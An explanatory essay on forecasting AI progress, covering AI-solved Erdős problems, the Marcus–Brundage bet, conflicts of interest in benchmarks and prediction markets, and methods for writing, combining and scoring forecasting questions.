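On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, made the same mistake when he posted what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. By January 4, Barreto and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. The story is in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

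These early successes were modest. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". A problem that stayed open for 50 years may never have received serious attention. In early 2026, Scientific American still judged AI "nowhere near" able to solve major open problems.

On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Fields Medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a top mathematics journal "without any hesitation". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed on August 1. The Navier–Stokes proof came in September and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

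Three large trials give the number of problems attempted as well as the number solved:

| Trial | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind team, January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems | 4, plus 9 with forgotten solutions | 0.6% |
| Second DeepMind team, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 major open problems | 372, including partial solutions | 9.3% |

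The trials used different problems, so the shares don't form a trend line. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the results in the last row. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 results, or about 234, as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Full solutions are about 6% of the problems attempted. Complete, computer-checkable Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal.

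A mathematician who commented on Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* had played down the May result partly because it was a counterexample, which can be a less satisfying way to settle a conjecture. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, so that objection doesn't apply to most of them.

Schmidt's one-year deadline for world-class AI mathematicians passed in July 2026. By then AI had produced one result that a leading mathematician considered fit for a top journal, and Fortune (2026) reported that month on an AI solution of the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. A few brilliant results don't necessarily make a world-class mathematician, so a strict grader could say the prediction was a few months early. By October that objection was hard to defend. Schmidt also predicted world-class AI programmers within one or two years,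 and that deadline is July 2027.

Marcus's "pure fantasy" was a worse forecast than Schmidt's. He and Davis reasoned that an AI system had proved only one theorem of middling importance by itself, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. That record justified doubt, but it came from a very different kind of program, and "pure fantasy" allowed no chance that Marcus was wrong. Elsewhere in the article, he and Davis wrote more carefully that only time would tell whether Olympiad results mattered for research.

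### Marcus's forecasts and his bet with Brundage

Marcus has often been right about dates. In 2025 he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of ten listed tasks by the end of the year, and Taylor marks this as correct.

Marcus's predictions for 2024 show that a sceptic's claims can also be too vague to grade. He counted all seven as correct, while a critic he had asked to review them gave them 3.25 out of 7. One prediction was "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". The part in brackets was correct, since no GPT-5 appeared that year, and Marcus wanted credit because many people had expected one. In January 2024 a prediction market had put the chance at 76%. The critic disputed the words "No massive advance", replying that 2024 brought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that these were a massive advance whatever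 their name.

The ten tasks come from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
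3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
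10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage needs at least one of these three even if AI can do all seven other tasks, and another for each of the seven it fails. If each of the seven had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of AI doing all of them would be 48%.

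If Marcus loses the bet, he will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; if Brundage loses, he will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. These terms favour Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or 91%. In early 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The bet may be weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than that gap suggests, because both men have promised to donate their own sum whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

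The terms avoid some common traps. AI only has to be able to do a task with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so a task can count even if nobody has attempted it. The systems may be somewhat specialised, but they can't be ten completely separate ones. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, with wide discretion and as much time as it needs.

The bet is still open. In September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". That estimate already looked too low for the reading tasks, one of which Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass in 2025. The proof task also looks much closer since OpenAI's October results, about 156 of which came with complete Lean proofs. But the bet requires AI to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, whereas OpenAI's model converted its own proofs.

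The judges may also have to decide whether proving the Riemann hypothesis is a "Nobel-caliber" discovery. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and they would have to consider how much Levent Alpöge contributed. Marcus is a party to the bet, so his count of zero deserves the same caution as a company's count of its own successes.

Other sceptical claims have been clearer than Marcus's. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a sceptic loses $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026 and wins $25,000 if there is one. Those odds favour him if the chance of a crash is above one in six. The two sides defined a crash as meeting at least two of three written criteria, and his opponent has already asked for payment.

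### Attention and repeated dates

Forecasters mostly ask about what is already in the news, which is itself a biased selection. Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, notes that a symposium for the FrontierMath benchmark got more press coverage than a similar workshop held by DeepMind and the Institute for Advanced Study. The Erdős problems attracted AI companies partly because Bloom had collected them in one place. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, areas that suit language models. A forecast about famous Erdős problems therefore covers some of the mathematics where AI is strongest, and generalizing from it to all of science will probably lead people to expect too much.

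Repetition can also make a forecast seem more widely supported than it is. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The scenario then made 2027 famous, although its authors considered it only the most likely year. A reader who sees "2027" in a dozen articles may think that a dozen independent sources agree, when the articles all trace back to a few people who had read one another's work.

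A familiar date can shift a forecast by years. If a forecaster's own analysis gives 2036, giving a third of the weight to the familiar date of 2027 moves the forecast to 2033. That is reasonable if the people who predicted 2027 know something the forecaster doesn't, but if they used the same public charts, the forecaster has counted the same evidence twice.

### When a company pays for the test

OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's record score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known about the funding. The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and Epoch AI kept some of them hidden from OpenAI. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open.

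A company that holds the test questions can raise its model's score by more than it raises the model's ability, even without training on any of them. It can notice which kinds of questions the model fails and look for similar training material, or try several versions of the model and announce the one that does best. The company also chooses when to announce a result and how much computing power to use.

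Testing models on problems the company hasn't seen helps, but a small set of them can reveal only large distortions. If a model's true success rate is 40%, chance alone can put its score on 50 such problems anywhere from about 26% to 54%, so a five-point advantage on the problems the company has seen couldn't be distinguished from chance. Comparing the company's models with those of rivals that had no access to the problems is a useful second check, since a leak should help only the company's models.

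The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad offered such a comparison for self-reported results. The contest's organisers had supervised DeepMind's attempt but not OpenAI's, and Tao refused to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. Tao's rule was sound, but a forecaster who treated OpenAI's result as probably false would have been wrong, since the two models solved the same five problems. The exaggeration was in the commentary. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the result might come to look like a "moon-landing moment", although the models had tied for 27th place.

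### Trading on a release date

A company's employees can use what they know to profit on prediction markets. In many markets, traders bet on whether a model will come out by a certain date, and the people preparing the launch may know the answer weeks ahead. OpenAI dismissed an employee in early 2026 for using confidential information on prediction markets.

Suppose a share that pays $1 if a model comes out by June 30 costs 30 cents. An employee who knows the launch date spends $10,000 on shares at an average of 50 cents each, which pushes the price up to 80 cents. When the model comes out, the shares pay $20,000, so the employee doubles the money at other traders' expense.

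The price is now closer to the truth, which is why some economists defend insider trading. But outsiders can't tell what moved it. If half of such jumps come from insiders, who are right 95% of the time, and half from rumours that are right 30% of the time, the real chance after a jump is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 ≈ 63%

and a reader who trusts the 80% will be overconfident. Ordinary traders who keep losing to insiders may also leave, and then the price contains less of everyone else's knowledge. An employee with a large bet may even be able to delay a launch. Insider trades spoil track records too, because a trader with a perfect record on release dates may have a well-placed friend rather than good judgement.

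### Whether to ignore interested parties

After Musk's postponements and Weil's post, it is tempting to ignore anyone who profits from AI. How much a claim should change a forecast depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the claim if true / chance of the claim if false)

If a company leader would make an optimistic forecast 90% of the time when progress is about to be fast and 60% of the time when it isn't, the forecast is 1.5 times as likely when fast progress is coming. A forecaster who gave fast progress a 20% chance should raise that to 27% after hearing it. The forecast is still evidence of fast progress, though weak evidence because the leader has an interest in sounding optimistic.

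A result that others can check deserves far more weight, whoever announces it. Collas (2026) argues that mathematics is unique among the sciences in this respect, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's authority. Some researchers wait for such a check before announcing a result. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, reports that in September Tristan Buckmaster held back one of his and Alpöge's results on fluid equations because Lean had not finished verifying it. Weil could likewise have checked his October 2025 claim by asking Bloom.

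The record of company leaders is mixed. Todd found them only slightly too optimistic over 18 months, while most other groups expected too little progress. But of the three claims in the table by people who were running AI companies, Musk's and Amodei's did not come true by their deadlines, and Altman's avoided being false only because he used the word "may". Most of the dozen predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded, which came from many kinds of people, were also too optimistic. She notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI.

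Both findings can be true if leaders are usually right about the direction and wrong about the date. One prediction in Taylor's review gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. That didn't happen, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came nine months after the deadline. Someone who dismissed the idea because the deadline had passed would have been badly surprised.

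Todd's rule of thumb, that what leaders expect in six months takes six to 18, allows for this. But tripling the time adds only a little to a short forecast and years to a long one. The rule would give Hinton until 2031, Musk until 2029 and Altman until the start of 2028, so none of them could be wrong yet. Schmidt needed little or none of the extra time. The rule is useful for adjusting a forecast, with the leader's date as the early end of a range, but a missed deadline should still count as a miss when the forecast is graded.

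Ignoring interested parties is also becoming impractical. Sawhney took leave from Columbia to work for OpenAI. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on OpenAI's unit distance proof in May 2026, announced in July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, that he was leaving academia to join the company. Anyone can still check the proof he praised, but outsiders can't check METR's estimate of how fast research is moving inside Anthropic, because much of the evidence is secret.

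## Writing, combining and scoring better questions

A writer who replaces a vague question, such as whether AI will be able to do a software engineer's job by the end of 2028, with one precise question has to accept any difference between the two. A few questions with different weaknesses are usually safer, because they are unlikely to all fail in the same way.

A question writer should first find out how the answer will be used. Sempere thinks that forecasts are most valuable when they inform a specific decision, and that AI forecasting has mostly aimed at a general understanding of the field. A college deciding whether to expand its software engineering degree, for example, needs to know about the ordinary work employers give junior engineers, so a question about the hardest problems AI can solve would be of little use.

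If the writer postpones this step, the question may change after people have answered it. One Manifold market covers the prediction in *AI 2027* that AI will be able to do everything a computer science degree teaches. In August 2025, the market's creator clarified that this would require "an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer". Passing every exam in a degree is much easier than replacing an employee, so earlier traders may have bet on a different event.

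### Four questions instead of one

The college could ask:

> 1. Tasks: What is the longest 80% time horizon that METR will report for any AI system released by December 31, 2028?
> 2. Work done: If an AI system and junior engineers each do 300 ordinary tasks from companies' backlogs, what will the AI's acceptance rate be as a percentage of the engineers'?
> 3. Employment: By what percentage will the number of software developers employed in the United States change from 2026 to 2028?
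> 4. Panel: Will most of a 51-member panel agree that, on December 31, 2028, a commercial AI system could do the job of a typical software engineer with two years' experience?

| | Tasks | Work done | Employment | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | METR's published results | An independent trial with judges who don't know who did each job | Bureau of Labor Statistics, annual average | Secret vote |
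| Deadline for the result | February 28, 2029 | March 31, 2029, for work done in late 2028 | First figure published by June 30, 2029 | Vote in February 2029 |
| Tools and cost | Any tools, one submission per task, no dearer than a person | The same, with access to everything the engineers can see | Does not apply | No dearer than an engineer, with no more supervision than a new colleague needs |
| If nobody else runs it | The college tests the best system on 30 month-long projects | The college runs the trial from a reserved budget | No substitute | The college holds the vote |
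| If the source changes or vanishes | Use new tasks only if METR tests some old models on them too; otherwise the college's test | Accept another trial with the same kind of judging | Use the Bureau's conversion to any new job categories; otherwise Ambiguous | Fill gaps from a reserve list; Ambiguous if fewer than 35 people vote |

The college also names a resolver, Farah, who decides disputes on all four questions, and a deputy in case she can't. Neither may enter forecasts.

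A good indicator resolves Yes if the event has happened and No if it hasn't. None of the four does this reliably, but their errors differ. Suppose the college thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can do the job. It also thinks an AI would have a 95% chance of reaching a time horizon of 160 hours if it could do the job, and a 20% chance if it couldn't. Reaching 160 hours would then raise the college's estimate that AI can do the job from 30% to 67%, while falling short would lower it to 3%.

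For a 10% fall in employment, the corresponding chances might be 40% and 10%. A fall that large would raise the 30% to 63%, but its absence would lower it only to 22%. Employment might hold up because cheaper software increases demand for software, or drop because of a recession. Sempere adds that businesses often automate by changing the product, as when a restaurant designs its menu around what machines can cook. Employment is still the closest of the four measures to what the college's graduates will face.

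The second question replaces a thought experiment with a test. Cotra defines near-full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. The definition is clear, but no company will run the experiment. A trial on 300 jobs is feasible, though if each job took a day, engineers' pay alone would cost $192,000 at $80 an hour.

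Existing trials measure how much AI helps people, not whether it could replace them. In a METR study, experienced open-source developers were on average 19% slower with early-2025 AI. Manifold's *By what percentage will using AI slowdown/speedup developers* covers a second study, and it resolves as N/A unless METR supplies a figure directly comparable with the first.

Lifland and colleagues face a similar choice in their own model. They give the most weight to how much AI speeds up coding, because they have a clearer idea of what speedup would correspond to automated coding. They give less weight to time horizons, although these are easier to measure.

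### What an AI may spend

An AI that does an engineer's work at ten times the engineer's pay can't yet replace the engineer commercially. The AI Digest survey for 2026 has a detailed rule for setting the AI's budget, which Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* reproduces. The resolver ranks the tasks by what it would cost to have people do them. If the AI solves 60% of the tasks, its budget is the human cost of the cheapest 60%, plus the human cost of the most expensive task in that group for each task the AI failed.

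If ten tasks would cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000, and the AI solves six, it may spend up to $4,500 on all ten. That is $2,100 for the cheapest six tasks plus $600 for each of the four failures. The rule also bars automatically selecting the best of several attempts where that would be unfair to people.

This is a fair comparison, but someone has to estimate what it would cost to have a human do each task. A question about a composite index would require the resolver to check dozens of benchmarks, which they probably won't do.

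### When the source changes

Benchmarks can change while keeping the same name. According to Epoch AI, an update in July 2025 changed most tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, and about 10% of its tasks rely on live data from the web. Forecasts made that January of its year-end score were therefore judged against a different version of the test. The problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro also change, so the Forecasting Research Institute warned that later scores could be lower than GPT-5.2's 33%.

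Precise wording doesn't help if nobody produces the result needed to resolve the question. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked for the best score on "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", but the AI Digest organisers had results for only five. A fallback clause could have required them to run the other two or cancel the question.

The 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey has more such clauses. One new question is whether Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* lists two acceptable wordings for the poll and lets the resolver accept a comparable one. If the polling company YouGov runs no such poll in the second half of the year, the question resolves as Ambiguous. The survey also lets the resolver decide whether to count results for models released in 2026 but tested later.

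Another new question, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, allows a new set of tasks if the set is a clear successor and its tasks are about as difficult as old ones of the same length. METR reported results on new, harder tasks in November. The clause has kept the question resolvable, but the resolver now has to judge whether those tasks qualify.

The college's fallback is weaker than its main source. If an AI completes 24 of the 30 month-long projects, its observed success rate is 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. The test also covers only one task length. Commissioning 30 new projects of 160 hours each would cost $384,000 at $80 an hour. Projects that companies have already paid for would be much cheaper to use, but their solutions may have leaked into training data.

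An easier fallback is to let a few experts resolve the question as Yes if they are 95% sure that a competent laboratory could pass the test. However, forecasters must then also guess how cautious the experts will be.

### A named resolver

Eli Lifland makes the final decision on disputes in the AI Digest survey, so forecasters know whom to ask before they answer. A known judge can also explain decisions and judge related questions consistently.

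Lifland also publishes forecasts, so he has a stake in how questions resolve. AI Futures Project notes that he stayed anonymous on the 2025 leaderboard because he was resolving the questions and had chosen the scoring method. Anonymity removes the reward of a high public rank, but it also prevents others from checking whether a close decision on a question helped his score. Barring Farah from forecasting is simpler, though such a rule may exclude the people who know the subject best.

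### Reading the question back

Before opening the questions, the college should ask several people to restate each one in their own words and describe a result that would count as Yes and one that wouldn't. Experienced forecasters misread questions too. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 AI Digest survey, thought its revenue question asked about the whole year's revenue, but it asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve. Epoch AI read 33 respondents' explanations of their answers to this question. Nine clearly used the right measure, two clearly used the whole year's revenue, and 22 were too vague to tell.

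The doubling-time question confused some traders as well. Its answer comes from a line fitted through the record-setting models of the preceding twelve months, so one lucky result matters less. One trader expected a time horizon of 19 to 24 hours by the end of 2026 and asked several times how to turn that into an answer. Another wrote that a three-month doubling time would require a time horizon of about 43 hours by late November, then corrected this to 85. A third pointed out that if METR published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the answer for 2026 would be 3.7 months, based mostly on models from 2025.

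If each pilot reader has a 20% chance of revealing a particular misreading, five readers will reveal it 67% of the time and ten readers 89%. Five is a sensible minimum for a question that hundreds of people will answer. Pilot readers will mostly catch confusing words and are less likely to foresee that a company will drop a risk category or that a benchmark will change.

### Asking for a belief and a vote

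The panel question needs two answer boxes, to avoid the confusion over LEAP's "rapid progress" scenario:

- What is the chance that AI will be able to do this job?
- What is the chance that most of the panel will agree that it can?

Ana might answer 30% and 45%. The gap shows that she expects the panel to be too easily impressed. Only her second answer can be scored, so she has less incentive to think hard about the first. The college should still ask for the first, because that is what it wants to know.

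In LEAP, the forecasters also belong to the panel whose opinion they forecast, so a panellist who has predicted a Yes vote has a small reason to vote Yes. The college can avoid this by recruiting two separate groups, but it would have to find 51 more people.

### Thresholds along a scale

A question with a single threshold loses information. If the college asked only whether the time horizon would reach 160 hours, results of 150 hours and 5 hours would both count as No. Using several thresholds shows how close the result came, and each can correspond to a different rate of progress.

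The table shows the doubling time needed to reach each threshold by the end of 2028, starting from the 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR published in May 2026.

| Threshold | Roughly equal to | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | A working day | 23 months |
| 40 hours | A working week | 8.6 months |
| 160 hours | A working month | 5.6 months |
| 640 hours | Four working months | 4.1 months |

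The 8-hour threshold is probably too easy for the college to learn much from it, since even the older seven-month trend would pass it with time to spare. The other three thresholds separate slow, moderate and fast progress. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) uses the same method and gives traders the corresponding doubling times, about seven months for 8 hours and 5.3 months for 12 hours. It also allows two months after its deadline for late results.

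A crowd's answers to several thresholds also show its median. At one point, traders in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 53% chance to more than 20 hours and 45% to more than 21, so their median was a little over 20 hours. They gave 34% to more than 24 hours and 27% to more than 30. With METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, a question about only the 24-hour threshold would have been a clear Yes, but one about only the 30-hour threshold would have been a No so far.

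Extra thresholds take more of forecasters' time without adding much independent evidence. Under Metaculus's weighting for logically related questions, four thresholds count as only about 1.9 questions.

### Combining measures in an index

The college could also combine several measures into one number. Sempere recommends this for vague ideas such as human-level AI, following a method from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group. He warns that writing many overlapping questions takes more resources and that forecasters can find them dull.

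The best-known index of AI ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Epoch AI page on interpreting it notes that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a test chosen today might be useless by the end of 2028. The index combines many tests with a model similar to those in item-response theory:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the AI model's index value, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. An AI gets a higher C for doing well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a higher D if capable AIs do badly on it. Epoch AI estimates all these values together. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this makes it possible to compare AIs that have never taken the same test.

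The index's units have no natural meaning. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* matches its scale to Epoch AI's by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ten points are half the gap between those two models. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark.

An index also doesn't show which skill has changed. If AI improves greatly at mathematics and not at all at finding faults in code, the index rises but the college's graduates face no new competition. The four-axis version instead estimates four abilities for each model. One reason for it is that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so they have no single level of difficulty. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, and the software one would suit the college better.

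Saturation also makes an index less precise. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates a model's index value from a single benchmark score. One score gives an estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75. A score of 95%, where the curve is nearly flat, gives 176 ± 4. The post's simple model probably overstates the effect, because scores vary less near the ends of a benchmark's range.

Adding new benchmarks helps, but it changes the index, which had 37 benchmarks when the AI Digest organisers wrote their 2026 question and has since grown to 41. They planned for this by choosing to resolve the question with Epoch AI's official scores at the end of the year. If the meaning of the scores changes, Lifland may adjust them or declare the question Ambiguous.

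### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. The answers can show which evidence would change people's minds. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

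They measured progress in *effective compute*, which accounts for both larger training runs and better methods. If a training run uses twice as much computation, and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would be three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in a two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Median chance of threefold acceleration | Specialists | Superforecasters |
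|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition cut the gap from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. A very high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have changed little because many participants already expected one by 2027. Month-long projects are therefore the better test for settling this disagreement.

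The pilot did much less to settle what acceleration would lead to. The superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the specialists' was above 18%. The gap remained when forecasters assumed threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Part of the problem was that the specialists generally took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on this.

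Conditional answers also allow a check on consistency. Someone who gives acceleration an 8% chance overall and 18% if the condition is met can't give the condition more than a 44% chance. If she gives it 25%, her chance of acceleration without it must be

(0.08 − 0.25 × 0.18) / 0.75 ≈ 4.7%

So she should also lower her forecast if AI fails the test. The medians in the table need not be consistent in this way, because different people may supply them.

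The college could ask for the chance of a 10% fall in employment if the time horizon reaches 160 hours by the end of 2027. It can score the answers only if the time horizon reaches that length. If the chance of that is 20%, about four in five such questions will never be scored. A high answer also wouldn't prove that AI causes the job losses, because a boom in AI investment could first produce better models and then end in a recession.

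### Combining and scoring the answers

The median is a good default for combining forecasts. The AI Digest survey takes each person's median forecast, then uses the median of those. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest for forecasting bots, most of the winners also combined several forecasts for each question.

A median can be misleading when forecasters fall into two camps. Suppose every superforecaster in the METR pilot gave an extreme event a lower chance than every specialist did. With ten superforecasters and eight specialists, the overall median would lie between the two highest superforecaster answers. Adding three specialists with similar views to the other eight would move it to the lowest specialist answer, perhaps from below 1% to above 10%, even though nobody had changed their mind. The college should publish each group's median and the spread of answers alongside the overall median.

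It should also write down its baselines before anyone forecasts. For the first question, the "no change" baseline is 3.1 hours, and the trend baseline is about 72 hours if the doubling time is seven months or 750 hours if it is four months. Recording both trends stops anyone from later choosing the one that makes a favoured forecaster look best. For the panel question, the college can hold a first vote now and use the result as the baseline.

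A forecaster's skill score can depend heavily on the baseline. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score at the end of the year would be 169. The top score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so extending the trend gave 169.5. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. If that is still the highest score on December 31, and changes to the index haven't shifted the scale, Cotra will have missed by 5 points, "no change" by 20 and the trend by 4.5. Using the size of the miss as the score, her skill would be 0.75 against "no change" and −0.11 against the trend. Her forecast was sensible, but extending the trend would have been about as accurate.

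### Reading a forecast in the news

Suppose that a headline reads "AI will replace software engineers by 2028, experts say". A reader can check:

1. What exactly did someone ask the experts? "Replace" could mean passing a test, doing work that employers accept or eliminating jobs. The original wording matters more than the article's summary.
2. Who will settle it, by what date and from what source? If there is no answer, nobody will be able to show that the forecast was wrong.
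3. What would "no change" or the current trend give? The starting figure should be recent and have a date.
4. Is 2028 the most likely year or the median? A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog describes a widely shared chart that showed Kokotajlo's mode beside Lifland's median. The date may also depend on a condition, such as AGI arriving before 2100.
5. How wide is the range, and is it meant to contain half of the possible outcomes or 90% of them? A date without a range hides most of what the forecaster believes.
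6. Who gains if people believe it? That could be a company raising money, a critic with a reputation to defend or a website that sells forecasts.
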